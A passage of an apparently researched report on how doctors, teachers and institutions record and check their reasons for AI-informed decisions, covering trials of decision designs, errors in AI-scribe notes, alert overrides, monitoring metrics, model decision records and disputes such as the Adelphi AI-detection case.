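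When the AI system was wrong, workers without AI still found the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw the suggestion immediately found it only 8% of the time, and those with a forcing design found it 27% of the time. Across all the meals, workers with a forcing design did no better than those who saw the suggestion immediately (57% and 56%), so they must have done slightly worse when the AI system was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the improvement may have little to do with deciding first in particular.

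*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI system's findings from the start, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing the system's. The table gives their accuracy for the abnormalities on which radiologists rarely disagree.

| | AI finding right | AI finding wrong |
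|---|---|---|
| Saw AI findings from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Committed first | 94% | 66% |

On these averages, committing first would improve accuracy only if the AI system were wrong more than a third of the time (2 ÷ 6), but it was wrong 6% of the time across all the abnormalities. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that independence is a benefit in itself. The radiologists who committed first changed only 5% of the judgements on which they disagreed with the AI system. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Some of them may have been defending their first answer instead of reconsidering it.

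Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked participants for reasons, which the previous two experiments did not. They gave 70 US physicians written cases and asked for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. One group answered before consulting a customized version of GPT-4, and the other consulted it from the start.

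The physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the software's analysis. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, not significantly different from 82%. The order made almost no difference to how well they stated the evidence for and against each diagnosis. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who consulted the software from the start scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). GPT-4 alone scored about as well as either group. This is evidence that doctors don't always do better by answering first, at least when the software is good.

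Having the physician answer first also made the software's answers less independent. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the software's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when she had pasted them in first, compared with 3% when the software went first. The software had been instructed to ignore her answers. The instructions published by Lopez and colleagues have the software offer to take the clinician's assessment before it starts its own analysis. It would be better to store that assessment where the software cannot read it until it has finished its own analysis.

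Making a judgement first doesn't fully protect a doctor against bad advice, either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had reached a correct diagnosis alone occasionally dropped it for the software's wrong one. But if the record contains both judgements, a colleague can see that the doctor changed her mind, which adherence figures alone would not show, and ask what persuaded her.

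### Evidence for and against each option

A doctor who commits to a decision first still sees the AI's recommendation afterwards, with reasons that support it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving the recommendation out. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which options to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each.

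Miller's example is a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The software narrows these to three without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the software shows her the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour). She can then examine melanoma in the same way and make the decision herself.

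One way to calculate such evidence is to compare how common a finding is with and without the diagnosis:

weight of evidence = log<sub>2</sub> [P(finding, given the diagnosis) ÷ P(finding, given the alternatives)]

Suppose that bleeding occurs in 40% of patients with basal cell carcinoma and 10% of patients with the alternatives. Bleeding then has a weight of log<sub>2</sub> 4, or +2. If itching occurs in 15% and 30% respectively, it has a weight of −1. If the two findings are otherwise unrelated, the total is +1, which doubles the odds of basal cell carcinoma. A doctor who sees these totals for every option can work out which one the software would recommend, so leaving out the recommendation may not remove its influence.

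Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a system based on this measure. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the software than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They were also slightly more likely than those who saw a recommendation to rely on the software too little. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), their decisions took no longer.

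The choice between treatments X and Y suits this design, because the doctor already has an option in mind. Suppose she asks about both treatments and sees this:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| X | The patient did well on a similar drug | Kidney function is too low for X under the guideline |
| Y | The guideline recommends Y when kidney function is low | Y requires a hospital visit every month |

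She has a strong reason to look at the kidney result, since most of the case for Y depends on it. She finds that it is four months old and orders a new test. If the new result is normal, the main objection to X is gone, and she can prescribe X and explain why. If it is low again, she has a reason to prefer Y that she has checked herself, and she can tell the patient what changed her mind.

The table does not determine how much the monthly visits should count. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help people work out what those affected by a decision value, so the doctor has to ask the patient. The table will also omit an allergy to Y if it is missing from the record.

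The doctor may know about the allergy herself. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose software that would let her add it. A language model would set out the arguments for a treatment and the objections to them as a diagram, and a separate program would work out which conclusion they support. If she added the allergy as an objection to Y, the program would recalculate, and its conclusion might change to X. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting such arguments would take longer than working alone, which it might well do in a short appointment.

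### Software that questions the doctor

Haselager and colleagues proposed another design for medicine in 2023, which they call a reflection machine. It gives the doctor questions about the decision she is planning instead of suggesting one. A typical exchange would have three steps:

1. The doctor enters her planned decision and her reasons.
2. The software searches the record for facts that fit the plan badly and turns them into questions or counterarguments.
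3. The doctor answers, and either keeps the plan or changes it.

If she planned to prescribe X, for example, the software might prompt her to explain why she expected the patient to tolerate it despite his low kidney result. Answering would exercise all four parts of justificatory agency. The software can produce a useful question without having the right answer, but it must find the relevant fact, because a doctor who gets ten irrelevant questions will probably stop reading them.

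The system that Everett and colleagues tested has some of these features. After the physician and the software had each analyzed a case, it showed where they agreed and disagreed, criticized each diagnosis and invited the physician to discuss the case. But the physicians also saw the software's diagnoses, so the trial doesn't show how much the criticism helped. Of the 43 physicians who had answered first, 14 never took up the invitation, though all 14 changed at least one answer. The software also failed to display the comparison in about 10% of this group's cases.

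Questions about values may need a different approach. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) describes software that could, for example, calculate measures of fairness and prompt people to reconsider what they want from the system. A school might learn that its early-warning system flags twice as many students from one neighbourhood. But if such prompts are rare, staff may lack the motivation to reflect on them.

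### Answering to somebody

None of these designs guarantees that another person will read the reasons. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied part of this problem in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students performed a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions less often failed to respond to events the aid had missed, and less often followed the aid when better information contradicted it.

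Two years earlier, in an experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Doctors and experienced teachers are probably more like the pilots than like the students, because they already expect to answer for mistakes.

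Some pilots also misremembered their decisions, recalling warning signs that had not been there. A reason written before or during a decision is less likely to contain this kind of mistake than one reconstructed for an inquiry a month later.

It also matters what people are held accountable for. A doctor who must account for how quickly she gets through her patient list has a reason to accept advice without checking it. If a hospital wants her to check the advice, it has to ask her about the quality of her decisions and accept that some of them will take longer.

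### Time, effort and borrowed reasons

Tao and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much time written justifications take for each bad choice they prevent. Each student saw four flawed suggestions, and requiring justifications reduced acceptance of them by 24 percentage points, so it prevented about one bad choice per student. Among students who did not accept everything, the eight justifications took about three extra minutes, which seems short for that benefit. But if only one suggestion in ten had been flawed, a student would have had to justify 40 choices to avoid one bad one, which would take about 15 extra minutes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm avoided, since 15 minutes is a long time to spend on improving a paragraph but very little to spend on avoiding the wrong chemotherapy.

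Committing first seems to take less time. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference, and Everett and colleagues found a difference of about a minute per case, which was not statistically significant. When they excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to a minute and a half and became significant.

People also dislike some of these designs, though perhaps less than critics expect. The workers in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the forcing designs as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. The veterinary radiologists who committed first found the AI system less useful. In Everett and colleagues' trial, about 95% of physicians in both groups said they would use the system in their daily work, but they had volunteered for a study of AI. At one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser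 who recommends an answer to one who gives evidence for and against their own ideas. People may feel differently at the end of a long shift, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

The benefits may go mainly to people who need them least. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking than to those who don't. Tao and colleagues similarly worry that a student who has never read any learning theory would struggle to notice an invented one. They could not test this because the activity was anonymous.

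A harder problem is that people may write whatever satisfies the form. "Clinically appropriate" would fit almost any treatment, so a colleague couldn't check it. Lumbroso (2026) suggests a useful remedy in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper mainly about AI agents that write software: every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. The doctor could write, "I chose X because the new kidney result is normal. With a low result I would have chosen Y." A colleague can then look up the result and check whether she treated similar patients accordingly. She could still make the condition up, but these checks might expose this.

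People can also ask AI to write the justification. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, 46% of the students said they had used AI on their drafts, before anyone asked them to justify anything. A chatbot could write eight sensible justifications in seconds, including conditions of the kind Lumbroso wants. There is little harm in a doctor using it to tidy up her own notes, but if she accepts the treatment and the justification with the same click, she has only approved a second text.

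These trials did not compare reasons that people wrote themselves with reasons that AI drafted for them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same mixture of good and bad recommendations, having one group write its own reasons and the other approve an AI draft, then questioning both groups with the text hidden. If the second group did as well as the first, there would be little reason to require doctors to write their own reasons.

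An institution can undermine any of these designs by leaving too little time for them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. A doctor with 90 seconds per case and no power to order a new kidney test could fill in every box and still be unable to act on what she wrote.

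## Field studies of records of AI-informed decisions

Doctors rarely fill in a form about each AI recommendation, but they write clinical notes every day. Another doctor can learn from a good note what the first one concluded and why. AI scribes now draft many of these notes from recordings of appointments, so if a patient later asks why she received a treatment, the answer may depend on text the software wrote.

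### Errors in AI-drafted notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts.

| Problem | Share of the 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| Omitted something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
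| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
| Misused or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had none of these problems. The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan and a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it.

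A physician who reads the draft carefully can correct such errors. But among the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing figures, physicians left 14.9% unedited. If serious errors were as common in the unedited drafts as in the rated ones, about 60 of the 7,545 notes (0.8%) would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The true number may be lower, because physicians probably left the best drafts alone, or higher, because a physician who corrects one sentence can still miss a mistake in the next.

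In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on a broader test in which 20 AI scribes processed simulated conversations between doctors and patients. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented steps such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that all 20 had at least one problem, and that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. These figures count the products that made a given mistake in testing, so they do not measure how often a typical note contains one.

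Medication errors also stand out in real use. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback from clinicians at a large US health system and found that the most significant risks concerned medication and treatment. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," and a colleague who read only the note would have had little reason to doubt it.

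People make mistakes in notes too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* compared notes from the developers' own AI scribe with notes physicians wrote from recordings of the same 97 visits. Reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, yet preferred the AI notes slightly more often. The comparison may favor the scribe, because physicians working from anonymized recordings know less than the doctor who saw the patient. HealthDay's *ACP lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) describes a separate study of five standardized cases, in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than notes from 18 people.

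### Reasoning that nobody said aloud

A scribe works from what people say, but a doctor does much of her reasoning silently. Suppose the doctor choosing between X and Y asks her patient how he travels to the hospital, because Y requires a visit every month. The scribe may write that he takes the bus and leave out why she asked.

*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a National Health Service pilot in the English Midlands. Some clinicians said that the scribe struggled to capture the reasoning behind their questions, so they began to explain it aloud. One family doctor described speaking as if there were "a ghost in the room". Some thought this made their consultations clearer, while others felt it made them sound robotic. Explaining their reasoning aloud could also help patients, who can object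 to a reason as soon as they hear it.

*Ambient scribe in general practice* found that AI-drafted notes were generally longer than doctors' own notes but recorded fewer symptoms. The scribe often summarized the physical examination badly because the doctor had not described the findings aloud in enough detail.

An AI scribe can also add reasoning that the clinician never did. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. One said "possibly" about a diagnosis during appointments, but the scribe wrote it as definite. Another had to say explicitly that tests were meant to confirm a diagnosis, or the scribe would write that it was already confirmed. Others found that the scribe had turned keywords mentioned in passing into separate diagnoses. One specialist prescribed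 certain drugs for overactive bladder, not for recurrent infections, but the drafts recorded the wrong reason and made the correct treatment look inappropriate.

The wording of a psychiatric note can have a similar effect. In simulated consultations described in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the AI scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician thought this was a good translation, but another reader may think the phrase reflects a more formal assessment than one question allows.

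These examples show that a draft can contain reasoning the clinician never did, but not how often this happens. Taylor's 11.5% covers all invented information, including invented facts. Clinicians seem to find the assessment and plan, where most of the reasoning belongs, especially weak. In online discussions analysed in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, they often called these sections "borderline useless", although people with complaints are probably more likely to post.

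Delegating the note may also affect the doctor's thinking. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* discusses the view that writing a note is part of clinical reasoning, because the doctor has to combine information and notice what she does not know. Ursin and Salloch worry that she could become an editor of someone else's account, but they also acknowledge that typing is not the same as reasoning and that less paperwork may leave her more attention for the patient. In the English pilot, a few users found that AI summaries, unlike their own notes, did not remind them of the consultation. This is weak evidence of harm, but it matters for answerability because a doctor often has to explain a decision months later with only the note to help her remember.

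### What clinicians change before they sign

Doctors can put their own reasons into an AI-drafted note by editing it. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Clinicians most often changed tests, procedures and other orders (40.0% of edits), symptoms (30.3%), medication (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). An edit could belong to several categories.

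Only 4.1% of the edits changed how certain a statement was, but these small changes can matter. A clinician who replaces "due to" with "likely due to" withdraws a causal claim that she might not be able to defend. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) likewise found that clinicians who replaced wording in AI drafts added hedges more often than they removed them.

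A hedge may, however, reflect legal caution rather than a doctor's doubt. In the Irvine interviews, one clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians also added details to satisfy billing rules or an insurer's conditions for surgery. Another doctor reading the note cannot easily tell which phrases record a medical judgement and which were written for legal or payment reasons.

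Many edits add information that the software had no access to. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 US encounters, working with the scribe company Abridge. They estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one edit that the software's inputs do not support. Such an edit may still be right, because the clinician may have seen a new laboratory result or spoken to a colleague. An edited note can therefore preserve the clinician's reasons better than a recording of the appointment.

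If a company trains its scribe on those same edits, the model can learn to invent laboratory results that are absent from its inputs. In an experiment with partly synthetic hospital records, Jeong and colleagues found that training on unfiltered edits increased unsupported content, while removing the unsupported edits first largely avoided this.

### Reasons for overriding an alert

Drug-safety alerts have been used longer than AI scribes, and many hospitals ask clinicians to give a reason when they override an alert. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, such as warning about two drugs that interact, but the reasons clinicians give are useful evidence about how records of reasons work.

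*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 52.6%, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts.

Many hospitals give clinicians a menu of reasons for overriding a drug interaction alert. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examines the menus from ten US sites. Three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. A reviewer can check the promise to monitor by looking for a later test. "Benefit outweighs risk" is much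 less useful because it does not identify the benefit.

Typed comments can reveal more than reasons chosen from a menu. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, studied 120 alert rules that had each attracted at least ten comments, and judged that 62 of the rules were broken. Irritated comments were a fairly good guide to which ones. Clinicians who disagreed with the software could therefore teach the hospital things about it that a menu would mostly have hidden.

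Override reasons cover only the cases where doctors disagree with the AI. Suppose doctors accept 900 of 1,000 AI recommendations and the hospital asks them to explain only the 100 they overrode. The hospital will have no reasons for the 900 acceptances, including any that doctors should have rejected. A hospital that wants to find automation bias needs reasons for at least a sample of the acceptances.

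### What Wisconsin's schools could say about a flag

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is one of the best-studied systems of its kind. It uses state records to predict whether students, mostly in middle school, will graduate from high school on time. Schools see an overall risk rating and ratings for attendance, behaviour, academic performance and mobility (how often the student has changed schools).

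The Markup, a news organization, reported in *False Alarm* (2023) that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. About one in four students with this prediction therefore did not graduate on time, compared with roughly one in ten across the state. A school could have given a parent these figures as a reason to look more closely at the student.

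Even this modest statement could mislead some families. The state's own analysis, which The Markup obtained, found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students. A Black student's parent would need to know that, because the average for all flagged students would overstate how reliable the prediction was for her child.

The system also used race as an input, so a complete explanation of a flag might have had to mention the student's race, which no teacher could offer as a reason for treating her differently. The four ratings would not have revealed the use of race. A teacher could have read them out accurately and still left out something that affected the prediction.

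Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated the system using almost a decade of data and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. By comparing students just above and just below a risk threshold, they estimated that the system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argue that schools could direct help just as efficiently using information about schools and districts, without making predictions about individual students.

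Their proposal would make the decision easier to defend. A district could offer tutoring to everyone at a school where many students do not graduate, and parents could check the graduation rate themselves. Nobody would have to explain why the software had flagged a particular child. However, the proposal would not help a struggling student at a school with a high graduation rate, and her teacher would still have to notice her.

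The state's data link risk ratings to graduation but do not include what a teacher did after seeing a flag, or why. A parent would have to get that information from the school.

### Decision logs in university courses

Some university courses ask students who use AI to keep a decision log. For each suggestion, the student writes down what the software proposed, what she did with it and why. An older model for software engineering courses is the architecture decision record, a short format that the programmer Michael Nygard described in 2011. It sets out a design decision, its context and its consequences. If the team later changes its mind, it marks the record as superseded and keeps it, so anyone can see which reasons failed.

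Students may not keep honest records if they expect to be punished for them. *Addressing student non-compliance in AI use declarations* (Gonsalves, 2024) found that as many as 74% of students at King's Business School in London did not comply with a compulsory declaration of AI use, partly because they feared the consequences. A decision log requires students to disclose much more than a declaration does. Those who fear a penalty have the most reason to leave out the entries a lecturer would most want to discuss. Doctors who worry about malpractice claims may also leave out entries.

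A lecturer can test a log by choosing one entry and asking the student to defend it against an objection. This takes a few minutes and works even if AI wrote the entry, because the student has to answer herself.

### Model cards, audit logs and decision records

An institution may have many documents about an AI system and still be unable to explain a decision. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed one common type, the model card, which describes a system in general rather than any particular decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a fuller document for US government agencies, a "Model and System Dossier" that would also cover monitoring and versions.

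An audit log records events, such as when a recommendation appeared and when the doctor opened or signed it. A decision record contains the doctor's own reasons. If a patient complains that his doctor wrongly chose X, these documents can answer different questions:

| Document | A question it can help answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Had anyone tested the software on patients with poor kidney function? | Why did it rank Y first for this patient? |
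| Audit log | Which version ran, and did the doctor open its recommendation? | Did she read the recommendation, and did it influence her? |
| Decision record | What reasons did she give for X? | Were these the reasons that moved her? |

The doctor's record and the log are more useful together. Suppose the doctor cites a normal kidney test in her record, but the log shows she opened the result an hour after she prescribed X. The test may help justify her choice, but it cannot have been her reason at the time.

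When AI drafts a note, the hospital also needs to keep the original draft, because the signed note alone does not show whether the doctor wrote "likely due to diabetes" herself or left the AI scribe's wording in place. Keeping every draft takes up storage and increases privacy risks, especially if the hospital keeps recordings too. The hospital could reasonably delete the recordings after a short period and keep the text.

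### How monitoring can mislead

A hospital or school cannot read every record, so it may monitor a few numbers instead, such as the override rate. This rate does not show whether people override the right recommendations. Suppose a system recommends the better of two treatments for 900 of 1,000 patients, and two doctors each override 10% of its recommendations. One overrides exactly the 100 wrong recommendations, so all 1,000 patients get the better treatment. The other overrides 100 at random, correcting about ten errors but rejecting about 90 good recommendations, so only about 820 patients get the better treatment.

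The share of a draft that a clinician changes has the same weakness. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found four clinicians who changed almost none of the terms in their drafts and 28 who changed a great many. The clinicians who changed little may have been careless, or they may have had simple cases and learned to speak in a way that the scribe handles well.

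More editing does not necessarily mean better notes, either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors supervising consultations edited the plan in at least half of the notes, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or plans after the edits. Taylor and colleagues sensibly suggest tracking the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes over time. A sudden rise in unedited notes would be a reason to read some of them, though it would not prove that anybody had stopped checking.

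Review times are most useful for showing that a proper review did not happen. A reviewer who approves a 20-page file four seconds after opening it cannot have read it on that occasion. A long review time proves much less, because the reviewer may have answered the telephone with the file open. It can also mean that the document is hard to use. One family doctor in the English pilot took five minutes to read an AI summary of the previous consultation, compared with 20 seconds for their own brief notes.

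Auditors can examine the reasons themselves in a random sample of notes, but small samples often miss rare errors. If 1% of notes contain a serious error, an audit of 50 notes will find none about 60% of the time. A hospital would need to audit about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor also needs something to compare with the note, since "Continue tacrolimus" looks reasonable to anyone who did not hear the conversation.

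In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes. Clinicians know what happened in the appointment, but one who missed an error when signing a note may miss it again. A hospital could have a colleague compare a few notes with the recordings, then ask the clinician to explain one decision from each. That would be slow, but it would test the clinician's reasons as well as the accuracy of the notes.

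### Two model records

The records below are short enough for a doctor or teacher to write when a decision has serious consequences or when she disagrees with the system. "Evidence" means that at least one study bears on whether the field is useful, and "advice" means that the field is based on expert proposals.

This is what the doctor might write if the new kidney test was normal and she prescribed X:

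| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Treatment-ranking software 4.2, run on 9 March | Advice |
| Output seen | Ranked Y above X because of low kidney function, and cited the guideline. Doctor already favoured X. | Advice |
| Independent evidence | The software used a kidney result from four months ago. A new test on 11 March was normal. | Evidence |
| Doctor's own reasons | Chose X because the patient did well on a similar drug and wants to avoid Y's monthly hospital visits. The new test removes the main objection to X. | Evidence |
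| What would change the decision | A low kidney result, or a poor response to X after four weeks | Advice |
| Uncertainty | The patient may not respond to X as he did to the similar drug. | Advice |
| Route of appeal | The patient can ask the doctor to reconsider, or ask the clinic for a second opinion. | Advice |

The physics teacher might write this after confirming that his student missed two problem sets because she was in hospital:

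| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Early-warning system 2.3, run on 3 March, using the school's current threshold | Advice |
| Output seen | "Will fail the final exam", with low quiz scores as the main factor | Advice |
| Independent evidence | She missed two problem sets while in hospital. Her earlier homework was complete. | Evidence |
| Teacher's own reasons | Offered one session on the missed work, because she has not yet covered it. Did not recommend summer school, because the flag is the only sign of a wider problem. | Evidence |
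| What would change the decision | A low score on the next quiz after she has caught up | Advice |
| Uncertainty | In testing, 30 of 80 flagged students failed. Her own risk may be higher or lower. | Evidence |
| Route of appeal | She or her mother can ask the teacher to change the plan, then the head of science. The school office corrects attendance records. | Advice |

The evidence for recording the doctor's and teacher's own reasons comes mainly from Tao and colleagues' trial of written justifications, whose participants were students. The case for the independent evidence field rests on the many errors researchers have found in AI output. Those errors show why checking is necessary, but not that the field makes people check. The field for the student's uncertainty has a stronger basis because it reports a measured result.

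The other fields in the record are based on advice. Caputo recommends documenting versions, because an update can change how a system treats people. Lumbroso suggests recording the condition that would change the decision. In *VERIFY*, Nawab (2026) proposes a six-item check for when a physician signs an AI-drafted note. This check could help her fill in the record, but it is also an expert proposal. Some laws require reasons or a route of appeal, but this is not evidence that a particular form works.

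Software could fill in the version and output from the audit log, leaving the doctor or teacher only a few sentences to write. An AI scribe should not draft the field for her own reasons unless she has stated them aloud, because otherwise the draft would be a guess, and she might sign it.

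## Court cases and appeals over AI-informed decisions

A doctor or teacher may never need the record of a decision, but if somebody challenges the decision, a court or appeal panel has to judge whether the reasons are good enough. In the best-known disputes, these bodies have rarely ruled on the software's accuracy and have paid more attention to what the affected person could see, who heard her objections and whether the person hearing them could change the result.

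### Scores that teachers and students could not contest

Two older disputes in education involved statistical formulas that few people would now call AI. In Houston, Texas, the school district rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which compare students' test results with the results a formula predicts. In a simple version, a teacher whose class averaged 63 when the formula predicted 60 would score +3. The district's version was more complicated, and SAS, the company that supplied it, treated the details as a trade secret. A teacher with a low score could not find out whether the formula's predictions for her students were too high or somebody had entered the wrong data.

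The teachers' union and several teachers sued, partly because teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. The district could not reproduce the scores either, and it had told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's.

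The judge did not find that any particular score was wrong, and he rejected a separate argument that using the scores was irrational. Later that year the district settled the case and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that nobody could independently verify.

In 2020, the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. For A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places, teachers proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Except in small groups, Ofqual's model relied mainly on the ranking and on the school's results in earlier years, which was a bigger problem than secrecy. If 20 students took chemistry at a school where a tenth of chemistry students usually got an A, the model would probably give an A to the top two and a B to the third, even if her teachers had proposed an A. About 39% of A-level grades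 in England were lower than teachers had proposed.

Ofqual published more than 300 pages about the model on results day, so the third student could learn how it had produced her grade. But the explanation did little to justify the grade, because it depended so heavily on other students' chemistry results. Under the original appeal rules, her school could object that the exam board had used the wrong data, but she could not get an A by showing that her work deserved one.

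Four days after the results, the government gave in to protests and gave students the higher of the two grades. No court ruled on the model. The remedy inflated grades, raising the share of entries awarded an A or A* from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. It also favoured students with generous teachers over equally good students with strict ones.

### A 100% score at Adelphi University

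In January 2026, a judge on Long Island annulled Adelphi University's finding that a student had used AI to write an essay (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The judge sits in the New York State Supreme Court, which is a trial-level court despite its name.

Orion Newby, who is autistic, was in his first semester at Adelphi University in 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme helped him with a history essay. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a score of 100% from the detection software Turnitin. Oelze also wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that can generate text. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classed the essay as human-written.

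Michael Lacombe, the university's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision. Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected the appeal two days later. He wrote that a group of faculty had reviewed the report and concluded that Oelze's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards.

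New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They can intervene if a university acts without a rational basis or fails to follow its own rules in substance. Marber found several faults:

- Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the finding depended.
- Newby did not get the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, which the university's code of conduct promised.
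- Lacombe failed to consider the results from the other two detectors.
- Lacombe decided both the original case and the appeal, so the promised right of appeal meant little.

Marber annulled the finding and the rejection of the appeal, and ordered the university to clear Newby's record and withdraw the sanction. She did not mention the zero in her order or award the tuition refund Newby had requested.

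Marber held that the university had not properly established its case against Newby, which is a good reason to clear his record whether or not he used AI. She did not decide who wrote the essay. CBS News New York's *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that a court found he had not used AI to cheat, but the opinion contains no such finding.

The opinion also suggests that nobody at the university took full responsibility for the decision. Oelze thought Lacombe's office would decide, while Lacombe's notice attributed the finding to Oelze. The faculty group endorsed Oelze's reasoning, but Lacombe's reply did not explain why the group found Newby's objections unconvincing. Newby had nobody who would answer his objections and change the finding if they were sound.

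Marber's reliance on the email is more debatable. Oelze advised Newby to tell Lacombe that he disagreed and that the essay "was not written with AI". Newby's lawyers called this a disavowal of the accusation. But Oelze may only have been explaining how to appeal, and Newby didn't treat the email as a retraction at the time, since he told Lacombe that Oelze had tried to be kind but had still made a big mistake. Even without the email, the other faults were serious enough that the university would have had trouble defending its decision.

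The university had reasons besides the score. According to Newsday, Oelze wrote that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby, "or any college student". The university told the court that he had relied on ten years of experience and thousands of papers. A professor's sense of a student's voice is evidence, but the student can't easily contest it unless the professor compares particular passages with the student's other work. It is also weaker evidence when a tutor has helped with the wording. The university could have asked the tutor what Newby wrote himself, or asked Newby to explain the essay's argument.

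### What a detector score can establish

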